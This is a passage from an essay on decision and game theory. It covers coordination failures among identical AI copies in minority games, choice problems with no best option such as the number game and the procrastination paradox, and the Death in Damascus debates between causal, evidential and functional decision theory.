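The copies behaved as if they ignored each other. When all 11 players ran the stronger model, they lost an average of 0.40 per round, compared with 0.26 when all ran the weaker one and about 0.25 for fair coins. But each result comes from only two or three runs, and the lone copy's advantage is within the margin of error. Six copies that share any rule also tend to choose the same side and lose, because six is a majority of 11, so the reversal doesn't show that the stronger model was predicting its opponents' choices.

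One-shot experiments show the same weakness more clearly. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. When pairs were rewarded for giving different answers, two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time on average, compared with 4% for pairs of people. One model, Gemma3-27B, matched its own copy 93% of the time. Many models reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but this doesn't help if both copies choose the same obscure city.

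Telling a model that it was facing a copy of itself also did little good. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models this in a range of games. In two-player games that rewarded different actions, several of the smaller models came close to the worst possible result, while GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best. Two copies that see exactly the same prompt and randomise independently between two actions will differ at most half the time. Luna's success therefore suggests that the copies found some difference in their situations, such as unequal payoffs, and used it to decide which copy took which action.

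### Ways to divide identical copies

Working out what the other players will do and then doing the opposite is a sensible rule as long as few others follow it. If every player is a copy of the same model, each is in effect choosing for all of them, so it needs a rule that still works when everyone uses it, such as tossing its own coin. If the copies differ in some identifiable way, the rule can also give them different instructions.

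*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a version of El Farol whose payoffs show how much this choice matters. Staying at home earns 1. Going to the bar earns 10 if fewer than 70% of the agents attend, and −2 otherwise. Suppose there are 100 agents.

If the agents randomise privately and each cares only about its own payoff, each goes about 72% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. Going must then be worth the same on average as staying at home, so the bar is crowded on three-quarters of an agent's visits. Each agent's expected payoff is 1, the same as if there were no bar.

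An operator who controls all the copies can do much better by having each go with probability 0.6. The bar is then rarely crowded, and the average payoff is about 6.2. This is not an equilibrium, since any one agent could expect about 9.6 by always going. The rule works only if the agents follow it even when breaking it would raise their own payoff.

Assigning roles works even better. If the operator numbers the agents and sends numbers 1 to 69, the average payoff is 7.21. No agent gains by disobeying, because a 70th visitor would make the bar crowded and get −2 instead of the 1 for staying home. But the same 31 agents miss out every night.

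A shared signal can fix this. Each night, all the agents see the same random draw of 69 numbers, and each goes if its own number is in the draw. The average payoff is still 7.21, but now every agent can expect it. Obeying the signal is a best response if the others obey, which makes this a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by the game theorist Robert Aumann. The signal would be useless if the agents had no numbers of their own, because identical copies would all respond to it the same way. Cavagna's players did not need numbers because they had different tables.

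Private randomness is the easiest remedy to set up, since it needs no numbering or communication, but models do not reliably use it. Chong and colleagues gave every player a private random number and permission to use it. The simplest way to use the number is to pick A if it is below one half. The stronger model's choices matched that rule only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the model did not regain its advantage. The right amount of randomness also depends on how many copies are playing. Chong and colleagues derive a formula for this in large populations. If six-elevenths of the players ran the stronger model, each copy would have to replace its choice with a coin toss about 86% of the time to keep the copies from forming the majority, so its skill at reading the other players would help it very little.

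Ballestero and colleagues had more success reducing agreement by telling models to write a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random. Pairing different models, giving them different personas, and sampling their text more randomly also reduced agreement. But even at extreme settings, more random sampling left the models agreeing more often than humans do, and it made them worse at games where they had to match.

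Assigned roles and shared signals require someone to number the agents and know how many there are. That is easy within one company's system, but harder when rival firms use the same model. Ballestero and colleagues describe two firms whose AI systems screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If one system reads CVs and the other reads cover letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive, but if both read the same documents, 69% are. The firms would benefit from agreeing which documents each system reads, but US antitrust officials already expect companies to ask whether their AI tools help them coordinate with competitors.

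## Naming the largest number, where no option is best

A player names any number below 100 and receives that much utility. Naming 99.9 is better than naming 99, and 99.99 is better still. For any number the player considers, the number halfway between it and 100 gives more utility. Randomising doesn't help, because any lottery over numbers below 100 has an expected utility below 100. The player would do better by naming a number slightly higher than that expected utility.

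The game comes from *The Number Choosing Game*, an essay in which the player could originally name any finite number. When a reader blamed the puzzle on unbounded utility, the author added the limit of 100. No payoff can exceed 100, but there is still no best choice. The essay also stipulates that there is no penalty for naming a long number.

By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of numbers has a highest value on that set. A set is closed if it includes every number that its members approach. The numbers below 100 approach 100 but don't include it, so the set isn't closed, and the payoffs have an upper limit that no choice attains. If the player could also name 100, that would be the best choice. The theorem also doesn't apply if the player can name any whole number, because that set isn't bounded. Nor does it apply if 100 is allowed but pays nothing,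 because the payoff then isn't continuous.

### Two players

A comment below the essay offers $1,000 to whoever names the highest number. Suppose Row and Column each write down a positive whole number in secret. The player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and a tie pays nothing. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because a player who has lost or tied could have won by going higher. Unlike in Matching Pennies, mixing doesn't help:

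1. Suppose Column uses any mixed strategy. Column's probabilities of naming 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 1.
2. For any small number ε, there is therefore some N such that Column names N or less with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. By naming N + 1, Row wins with at least that probability. Row can therefore bring its expected payoff as close to 1 as it likes.
4. In equilibrium Row can't improve its expected payoff, so that payoff must already be 1, which means that Row is certain to win. The same argument applies to Column, but they can't both be certain to win.

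For example, if Column names each number n with probability 1/2ⁿ, Row wins more than 99.9% of the time by naming 11. Column could spread its probabilities over much larger numbers, but Row could then win just as often by naming a larger number.

Nash's theorem doesn't cover this contest because the players have infinitely many actions. The minimax theorem's conclusion also fails, by the largest possible margin. If Row has to announce a mixed strategy first, Column can hold Row's expected payoff to almost −1, but if Column has to announce first, Row can expect almost 1. In the original Matching Pennies, both figures are 0.

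A cap on the numbers restores an equilibrium. If neither player may go above a million, both name a million and tie.

### Waiting for something better

The philosopher John Pollock described a version of this problem in which the choice is a date instead of a number. In a 1983 passage that appears in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), he contrasts ordinary fine wine, which improves for a while and then goes bad, with EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. Whenever the owner opens a bottle of EverBetter Wine, waiting longer would have been better, but an owner who always waits never drinks it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar trap for AI systems, where an agent can either tap a growing reservoir or leave it for another step.

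Each extra year of waiting to open the bottle makes the plan better, but the limit of these plans, never opening it, is worth much less than any of them. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this a discontinuity at infinity.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a man in Purgatory whom God offers two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. Every evening, before he can leave for Heaven, God offers him the same deal again, and he accepts for the same reason. After n days in Hell he has earned 2n days in Heaven, so he would come out ahead if he stopped, but he keeps accepting and stays in Hell forever.

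His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later ones he will accept. Eve avoids this mistake in another of their puzzles. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve wants as much as she can get without being expelled from the Garden of Eden. She will be expelled if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking the first piece gives her more apple and can't change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she is expelled.

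If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, she should ignore this argument. If there were finitely many pieces, some selection would be best, and it would include every piece worth taking regardless of what she does about the others. But there are infinitely many, and no selection is best. She should take some large finite number of pieces, even though one more would always be better.

Suppose Eve decides about one piece at a time and can't bind herself to a plan, such as taking a million pieces and then stopping. If she is also sure that taking one piece won't affect her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Each should recommend taking it, since that can't affect what the others recommend. An adviser who followed EDT might recommend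 against it, because doing so would be evidence that similar advisers would do the same, but Arntzenius and colleagues favour CDT and reject this reasoning. In their view, Eve is rational but loses the Garden because she can't bind herself.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects to excusing a decision rule on the grounds that its disasters only happen to agents who can't bind themselves. The same excuse would seem to apply in other debates in decision theory, for instance to two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, who could have had the million by binding themselves to take one box before the prediction.

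*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that agents like Eve can lose money through a series of trades even though their preferences have no obvious defect, so losing money this way does not prove that an agent's preferences are circular. But the examples require infinitely many choices, so they do little to weaken the argument that competition will eliminate agents who lose money in a short cycle of trades.

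### Leaving the task to a later self

Endless delay can also happen when a best action exists. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent whose goal is that a button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting seems safe. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

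Unlike the owner of the wine, this agent has a good option, which is to press the button now, but it fails to because it trusts its later self too much. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent departs from its default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To rely on a later version that uses the same proof system, it has to assume that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove this about itself in general, and adding it as an axiom makes the system inconsistent. Without the assumption, the agent presses the button, but it also can't justify harmless changes to its own code.

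Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. One is a stack of proof systems, each able to show that the one below is reliable. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites, so it can put off pressing the button at most seven times. The other is an endless series of systems, each able to show that the next is reliable about claims that a finite check could refute, such as "the AI never destroys the world". No finite check could refute "the button will eventually get pressed", because it could still come true after any amount of waiting. But if the agent discounts future rewards steeply enough, comparisons between its options can be stated as claims that a finite check could refute.

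Fallenstein and Soares report that almost the same paradox affects a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

### Settling for less than the best

An epsilon-best response is a strategy whose expected utility is within a small amount epsilon (ε) of the highest attainable value, or of the upper limit if there is no highest value. If the limit is 100 and ε is 0.01, any number from 99.99 up is good enough. If a wine's quality after t years is 1 − 1/2ᵗ, its quality after ten years is within 0.001 of the limit, which is 1.

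Arntzenius and colleagues suggest a similar guideline, "pick a large number", when utility has an upper limit. When it has no limit, they think an agent can only rank its options or adopt an arbitrary threshold. A small ε doesn't help in the two-player contest either. Each player could get arbitrarily close to 1, but their payoffs add up to 0, so at least one of them always gets 0 or less and falls short by at least 1.

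The goal "as much as possible" can't determine ε, because by that standard a smaller ε is always better and there is no smallest one above zero. Someone, such as the system's designer or user, has to choose it. They also need to specify what it is a fraction of, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 1,000 leaves its preferences unchanged but makes an ε of 0.01 a thousand times stricter.

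Even a small shortfall may matter a great deal. *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, the sequel to the essay on the number game, describes a version in which the number a player names is the amount of suffering relieved. After naming an enormous number, a player visits a planet where a dictator is torturing everyone and learns that a larger number would have saved them.

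An agent could also satisfice, economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. This works even if utility has no upper limit, but someone has to set the threshold, and the sequel argues that no threshold is objectively correct. An agent offered only 999 or a million would be irrational to take 999, so it is odd to call taking 999 rational when the agent could have had any number. An agent that always names a million would also refuse to pay two million to play, even though it could pay that and then name three million.

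These objections are weaker if the threshold is what the designer really wants. A workshop with an order for 50 chairs has no reason to make as many as possible. But "at least 50 chairs" is a different goal from "50 chairs", because it leaves open how many more the agent will make. Similarly, a satisficer with a threshold of 50 in the number game might name 50 or 99.99.

### Costs and deadlines

A penalty for longer numbers can make one option best without anyone choosing ε. Suppose a player in the number game loses 0.001 for each decimal place. Going from 99.99 to 99.999 gains 0.009, which exceeds the penalty, but one more decimal place gains only 0.0009, so the player should stop at 99.999. *The Number Choosing Game* accepts that the real world works this way, because people have limited time and some number best balances a higher payoff against the time needed to say the number.

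A penalty for waiting creates a best option only if it eventually outweighs the gain from waiting. If a wine's quality in year t is t and the owner discounts the future by 10% a year, the best time to drink it is year 9 or year 10, which tie. If the wine instead improves by 20% every year, the same discount leaves no best year, because each further year of waiting still makes the wine worth 8% more after discounting.

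Adding risk may not create a best option either. In another game from the essay, the player starts with 100 units of utility and can keep flipping a coin. Heads triples the total, and tails reduces it to zero. Each flip raises expected utility by half, so one more flip always looks worthwhile, but a player who never stops is certain to lose everything. Even a player who plans to stop after ten flips has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up with any utility, though the expected total is about 5,767 units.

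With a fixed deadline, the owner of the wine should drink it on the last day. But a goal like "as much as possible by Friday" can still have no best option if the agent can choose from infinitely many actions before then. Limited time and memory usually leave a real machine with finitely many options, so one of them is best, but the machine may not be able to find it. For example, for any limit on the length of a computer program, there is a largest number that a program within that limit can print before stopping, but no method can calculate that number for every limit.

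Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, argues that AI planners in the real world shouldn't look for the best plan. Suppose an office robot should deliver a document to office 1 rather than office 2. Delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery may be better than just delivering it to office 1. Delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is better than both, and adding another useful errand can reverse the ranking again. Pollock concludes that "optimal" isn't well defined for such plans. *Plans And Decisions* (Pollock, 2005) describes deciding as an open-ended process "without a precise target". The robot acts on a good overall plan and changes it when it finds an improvement.

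The example shows that it is a mistake to compare plans that cover different amounts of the robot's day, but there may still be a best plan for the whole day. Pollock's approach works either way, since it never requires a best plan. With this approach, how close the robot comes to the best depends on how long it can plan before it has to act.

### Is anyone perfectly rational here?

*The Number Choosing Game* concludes that perfect rationality, which it defines as maximising utility, is impossible in such cases. An agent that names a larger number is more rational than one that names a smaller number, but no agent is perfectly rational.

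One commenter compares the game to a linear programming problem, in which a computer maximises a quantity subject to constraints. Some of these problems have no maximum, and the correct answer is to report this. The essay's author replies that a player who has reported that there is no best number must still name a number. Another commenter finds the conclusion circular, because a definition that requires a maximum must fail when none exists.

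The second commenter is right that the result depends on how rationality is defined, but the formula that describes an AI system as choosing a best policy depends on that definition too. If rationality permits only the best option, it forbids every number in this game, and philosophers disagree about whether a theory of rationality may forbid every option. If rationality only ranks the options, the goal "as much as possible" still ranks 99.9 above 99, but it doesn't determine which number the agent will name. Predicting that number requires knowing what makes the agent stop, such as a time limit or a rounding rule in its code.

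## Death in Damascus, a choice against a predictor

A choice between only two options can also be unstable, as the time traveller's was. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) gives the best-known example, which comes from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, but Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

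Now suppose the man can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and he knows how Death decides where to look for him. Weeks ago, Death predicted which city the man would be in and wrote it in his appointment book. Death's predictions are highly reliable. The man dies if he is in the city named in the book, and otherwise he survives.

Let death be worth −10 and survival 0, and suppose for simplicity that Death is never wrong. If the man thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability p, he should also think that Death will be there with probability p. Under CDT, going to Aleppo is then worth −10p and staying in Damascus is worth −10(1 − p):

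| Man's probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −10 |
| 20% | −2 | −8 |
| 50% | −5 | −5 |
| 80% | −8 | −2 |
| 100% | −10 | 0 |

Whichever city the man expects to choose, the other looks better, so neither is ratifiable. This happens even if Death is fallible. If his predictions are right 60% of the time, a man who has settled on Aleppo should value it at −6 and Damascus at −4. The instability disappears only if Death predicts no better than chance.

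Under EDT, both cities are worth −10, because going to either is a sure sign that Death is there. The man should therefore be indifferent between them, whichever he is inclined to choose. If the journey to Aleppo has any drawback, EDT favours staying in Damascus, since he will die either way.

Some philosophers have tried to make EDT agree with CDT by giving the agent more self-knowledge. They argue that an agent who already knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction by choosing. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) examines a recent version of this idea. In Newcomb's problem, this version always leads to taking both boxes, but in Death in Damascus the result depends on how the agent's self-knowledge grows as it deliberates.

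### Deliberating until the options tie

Skyrms proposed that an agent should treat its own leanings as evidence and keep revising them. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes the process in four steps:

1. Calculate the expected utility of each option from current beliefs.
2. Raise the probability of choosing the option that looks best.
3. Adjust the probabilities of the relevant facts, such as where Death is, to match.
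4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose the man starts with a 20% probability of going to Aleppo and shifts it in favor of the city that looks better, by 2 percentage points for each unit of difference. Aleppo looks better by 6, so he raises the probability to 32%. It then looks better by 3.6, so he raises the probability to about 39%. His steps keep shrinking as he approaches 50%, where the cities tie and he has no reason to adjust further. If he moved 10 points per unit instead, he would alternate between 20% and 80% forever. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that continuous adjustment always settles at the tie in this problem, and that adjustment in steps does too if the steps shrink suitably.

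If going to Aleppo lowers the man's payoff by 1, the options tie when he thinks there is a 45% chance, rather than 50%, that he will go there.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent has to reach the tie before acting. James Joyce argues that an agent should use all freely available relevant information, and that each round of deliberation provides more until the agent reaches the tie. Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational agent would be at the tie from the start. Armendt rejects both requirements and holds that CDT applies at every moment, and that the rational act is whichever looks best when deliberation ends, even if it ends early because the agent is tired or has other things to do.

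Armendt therefore accepts the instability that troubles Gallow, and compares CDT to an adviser who keeps receiving relevant news. Such an adviser can change the advice without admitting that the earlier advice was wrong.

Armendt uses this defence against a well-known objection from the philosopher Andy Egan. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. She doubts that she will shoot, but believes she would hit him if she did. However, most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss. CDT favours shooting given her initial beliefs, which Egan thinks is plainly irrational. Armendt replies that Egan judges CDT's first verdict by beliefs that Mary acquires only once she leans towards shooting. At that point CDT favours not shooting, but leaning that way gives her reason to think that she lacks the lesion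 and would hit.

When the options tie, the man in Damascus still has to end up in one of the two cities. The philosopher William Harper thinks the man should in effect choose at random, with an equal chance of each city, while Joyce lets him pick either one for no reason. Armendt recommends picking as a shortcut, because someone who can see that deliberation will end in a tie doesn't need to go through it or calculate exactly where the tie is.

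### When Death can foresee indecision

Skyrms's model assumes that being undecided is worth the average of the options. At the halfway point each city is worth −5, so being undecided is worth −5 too. Schwarz thinks this is wrong if Death can foresee where an undecided man will end up, because the man is then certain to die and his indecision is worth −10. But the man doesn't know where Death is, so each city still looks worth −5 to him, and he would rather make a firm choice.

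A man who leans 90% towards Aleppo is still certain to die if he stays undecided, but he values going to Aleppo at −9 and staying in Damascus at −1. He prefers either option to staying undecided, so no state of indecision is stable.

In a sharper version, Death predicts firm choices with 60% accuracy but always foresees how indecision ends:

| Man's state | Value of that state | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
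|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly chosen Aleppo | −6 | −6 | −4 |
| Firmly chosen Damascus | −6 | −4 | −6 |
| Evenly undecided | −10 | −5 | −5 |

In every row, some option looks better than the state the man is in. Schwarz is tempted to say that he should firmly choose either city. This gives him a 40% chance of survival, while indecision gives him none. He will think that the other city would have been better, but he would think that whichever one he chose.

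In a comment on Schwarz's essay, Gallow replies that Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium however one lists the options. Suppose indecision is a third option, worth −10 wherever Death is. The only equilibrium then gives indecision a probability of 0 and each city a probability of one half. But giving each city a probability of one half seems to be the same as being undecided, so the theory both requires and forbids indecision. Gallow concludes that supporters of this approach shouldn't count indecision as an option. Without that option, the equilibrium still gives each city a probability of one half, but there is no contradiction.

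Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, but thinks deliberation can still end there. If so, a theory has to account for anything that punishes indecision. The half-and-half state is an equilibrium only if its value is the average of the values of the two cities, and that average ignores Death's ability to foresee the result. Gallow's reply works best if the probabilities only describe what the man believes he will do. Schwarz thinks the problem may remain even then, because Death could have a sister who kills anyone who ends up unsure.

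Schwarz also describes a case in which a ratifiable option exists but looks terrible. A man can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. The god Dionysos has probably predicted his choice, even if it results from indecision. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be waiting there to draw the man into a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in the other two cities. Another god will torture the man if he goes to Homs.

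| Man goes to | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

A man who has settled on either Aleppo or Damascus would prefer the other. If he has settled on Homs, he expects −20 there and −25 in either of the other cities, so Homs is the only ratifiable option. Yet a man who goes to Aleppo or Damascus will probably get −1, which is much better than −20.

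Schwarz offers a defence of going to Homs, modelled on the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The man can say that Dionysos foresaw he would be rational and prepared the gas, so torture is now the best outcome available. He may wish Dionysos had thought him irrational, but that would not be a reason to go to Aleppo.

If Dionysos never errs, Schwarz's own test allows an equilibrium other than going to Homs, although Schwarz suspects, without being sure, that there is none. A man who leans 10% towards Homs and 45% towards each of the other cities expects −2.9 if he stays undecided. He expects −2.95 from going straight to Aleppo or Damascus and −11 from going to Homs, so he has no reason to change. By staying undecided he accepts some risk of torture, but much less than certainty.

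Gallow would also send the man to Aleppo or Damascus, but on the grounds that an option's merit lies in how much better it makes things. If the man goes to Aleppo, he should think he is 9 units better off than he would have been in Homs, whereas if he goes to Homs, he should think he is only 5 units better off than he would have been in Aleppo. If the gas were worth −30, the 5 would rise to 10, and Gallow would send him to Homs.

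### Paying for a coin

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who sells coin tosses for a small fee. The man goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. Death can predict whether he will buy the toss but not how the coin will land. Buying it gives the man an even chance of surviving instead of almost certain death, so Ahmed thinks he should obviously pay.

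CDT never recommends paying for the toss. If x is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, going there is worth −10x and staying in Damascus is worth −10(1 − x). These add up to −10, so the better of the two is always worth at least −5, while the toss is worth −5 minus the fee. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, shows that deliberation doesn't change this, since it ends with equal probability on each city and zero on buying the toss. Under EDT, each city is worth about −10, so EDT recommends paying any fee up to nearly 5, half of what survival is worth to the man.

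One reply is that an undecided man is already a coin, and a free one. This works only if Death can't foresee how his indecision will end. Schwarz, in an earlier essay also called *Dicing with death*, compares the four possibilities. With death worth −10 and survival 0, the results are as follows if the follower of CDT stays undecided and the follower of EDT makes a firm choice:

| Death can foresee | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
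|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | −5 | −5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | −5 | −10 |
| Only how indecision ends | −10 | −5 minus the fee |
| Both | −10 | −10 |

Ahmed's objection depends on the third row. *Dicing with death* argues that even there CDT doesn't recommend indecision, and that no choice or state of indecision is stable. An undecided man is sure he will die, so the coin and both cities look better to him. But if he becomes sure that he will toss the coin, he should think Death equally likely to be in either city. Going straight to Aleppo would then give him the same chance of survival without the fee.

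Lu doubts that the third row is coherent. If Death predicts the man by simulating his deliberation, the simulation will end in the same tie, and it is unclear how Death could know which option the man will pick. But something in the man's brain has to break the tie, and a detailed enough simulation could include it. If a computer program broke ties with stored random numbers, anyone with a copy of the numbers could likewise predict its choice.

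Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker's movements before diving, using the gadget is sensible because it makes those movements uninformative. If he chooses a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget doesn't help and only leaves a scar. But if he saves 99% of ordinary shots this way, kickers who use the gadget will score half the time and the others only 1% of the time. Anyone who agreed with Ahmed about the merchant's coin will therefore want the gadget in this case too. Lu accepts that followers of CDT would do badly against Death but blames the situation, as defenders of two-boxing do.

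Joyce's and Armendt's replies to other unstable cases don't give the man a reason to pay for the coin. Joyce tells him to pick a city once the two tie, and at the tie they still look better than paying. Armendt lets him act at any stage of deliberation, but at every stage one of the cities is worth at least −5, so the coin never looks best. Mary's case is different because further deliberation makes the option that critics favour look best for a while.

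Risk aversion helps CDT in a case that looks similar. In the Frustrater, a puzzle by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. A reliable predictor put $100 in one box if she expected the agent to take the other, or $50 in each if she expected the agent to take the envelope. The boxes always contain $100 between them, so at least one must have an expected value of $50 or more, and CDT never favours the envelope.

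Solomon shows that an agent who dislikes risk can take the envelope without abandoning CDT. The agent values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected it to choose the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Each box is then worth 31.25, and the envelope is worth 40.

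This also helps with a choice that Spencer adds before the game, between taking $35 and facing the Frustrater. A risk-neutral follower of CDT expects that if it plays, it will choose a box and probably find it empty. It therefore takes the $35, although it could have played and taken the $40. A seller can exploit a similar gap between what such an agent expects and what it does by offering it the right ticket.

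But risk aversion makes no difference to Ahmed's case, as Solomon accepts. Leaving the fee aside, all three options at the tie have the same worst outcome, with the same probability. Solomon suggests that the man could reasonably be indifferent to a free coin. If he goes to Aleppo, his chance of dying is really either 0 or 1, depending on where Death is. The coin makes it one half, which is as likely to be worse as better. An evidentialist would reply that a man who goes to Aleppo without the coin should think his chance of dying is almost certainly 1.

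### Choosing for the predictor as well

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) argue that CDT misses a real connection between the choice and the prediction. Their functional decision theory (FDT) treats an agent as running an algorithm that turns its beliefs and goals into a choice. To predict the agent so well, Death must run the same algorithm or a close copy. The agent should therefore ask what would happen if the algorithm gave a different output, which would change both the act and the prediction.

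In one version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. The agent dies in Aleppo if its algorithm's output is to flee, and in Damascus if the output is to stay. Staying saves the dollar, so functional decision theory (FDT) recommends it. When fleeing is free but a truly random coin costs $1, buying the coin is worth $499 and going straight to either city is worth nothing, so FDT recommends buying the coin. The agent's leanings aren't part of these comparisons, so its deliberation can't undermine them.

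EDT agrees with FDT in both cases, but they differ when a choice is evidence of something that doesn't depend on the algorithm. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor who knows the truth sends a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if the rumour is false and the homeowner will pay, or if it is true and the homeowner will refuse. EDT recommends paying, because that would mean there are no termites. FDT recommends refusing, because the homeowner's algorithm affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites.

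FDT can also recommend an option that is worse than another option no matter where Death is. Suppose the agent can also climb Mount Olympus. After the costs of the climb, dying there is worth $500, because the dead talk to the gods, while surviving there is worth −$1. Going to Aleppo or Damascus is free. If Death is on Olympus, going to either city is worth $1,000. If Death is in one of the cities, climbing is worth −$1, which is worse than going to either city, even the one where the agent would die and get $0. CDT therefore rules out climbing. But Death will be wherever the agent goes, so agents who climb get $500 and agents who go to a city get nothing. FDT therefore recommends climbing.

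Defenders of CDT can answer, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that a friend who had read Death's appointment book would never advise the agent to climb. FDT also needs an account of what would be true if an algorithm gave an output that it doesn't give, which is like asking what would follow if a sum had a different answer. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that no full theory of this exists, and that they have no account of how similar two algorithms must be for their outputs to vary together.

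### If nothing is stable

Two plausible principles conflict in the version where Death always foresees how indecision ends. One is that every decision problem has at least one rational option. The other is that an option is rational only if it is ratifiable or if a stable state of indecision leaves it open. Schwarz considers four responses: every option is forbidden, the theory gives no verdict, the verdict is indeterminate, or a backup rule determines the choice.

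A theory that forbids every option gives up the first principle. Cubitt (1993), in *On the Possibility of Rational Dilemmas*, uses the term "feasibility dilemma" for a situation where an agent can't satisfy all the requirements of rationality. Cubitt takes an axiomatic approach to distinguishing conceptions of rationality that allow such dilemmas from those that don't. A separate question, which Cubitt calls the "numbers problem", is whether rationality itself limits how many options can be rational. A theory can therefore require that some option always be rational without requiring exactly one.

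*Dicing with death* gives a reason to take dilemmas seriously. Going straight to either city clearly isn't rational, and people may conclude from this that buying the coin is. That follows only if some option has to be rational. Suppose the man must give up his arms to get the coin. Once he is sure that he will do so, going straight to Aleppo looks much better, because he has the same chance of survival and keeps his arms.

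According to one argument, rational dilemmas can arise only if the agent is at fault or it is unclear how the options would turn out. A conclusive reason against an option must reflect how that option compares overall with the alternatives, so there can't be conclusive reasons against every option. This seems right when the choice is between two equally bad cities, but it is less obvious in the number game, where every option is worse than some other. The argument may also not apply to the man in Damascus, who isn't at fault but doesn't know which city would save him.

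If the theory gives no verdict instead, it doesn't imply that a blameless man is irrational. But Schwarz wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and an agent built on this theory would have no instructions when it met Death and no reason to avoid indecision, which is certain to kill it. The dilemma view can give the agent such a reason if it ranks forbidden options, just as 99.9 is better than 99 in the number game.

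The third response, that it is indeterminate whether going to Aleppo is permitted, fits the symmetry between the cities. This response is most plausible if only the choice of city is indeterminate. Indecision could still be determinately irrational, because it is worth −10 and either firm choice is worth −6. The man would then know that he should choose firmly, but he would still have to pick a city.

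A backup rule gives up the second principle. Weirich (1988) supplements causal expected utility with a second kind, which he calls "backtracking", and proves that the two together give a solution to every decision problem with finitely many options. Weirich had argued in *Decisions in dynamic settings* (1986) that an unratifiable option is rational in one version of Death in Damascus.

A simpler backup rule would be to follow EDT. EDT favours a firm choice over indecision, and the merchant's coin over either city. *Dicing with death* also ranks the coin first among the unstable states. But defenders of CDT reject EDT, so they would have to confine it to problems that no other rule resolves.

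Restricting the rule to cases where no option is ratifiable makes small changes matter too much. Suppose Dionysos's gas is worth −19 instead of −25. Homs is then no longer ratifiable, so the man goes to Aleppo or Damascus and expects −1. If the gas is worth −21, Homs is ratifiable again, and he has to accept −20.

Schwarz suggests avoiding this by evaluating groups of options as well as single ones. If the man supposes only that he will go to Aleppo or Damascus, both look worth about −0.5 and Homs looks worth −10, so the pair is ratifiable as a group. The pair is also much better than Homs, so the rule excludes Homs. Neither Aleppo nor Damascus is stable on its own, so the man may pick either.

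Taken literally, however, this proposal also permits taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Someone equally likely to take one box or both can expect about £500,000, while someone who has settled on both can expect only £51,000. The group containing one-boxing and two-boxing therefore beats two-boxing alone. No state of indecision between the two is stable, so the rule permits either, and a defender of CDT would have to amend the rule.

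## A program that defies its own prediction

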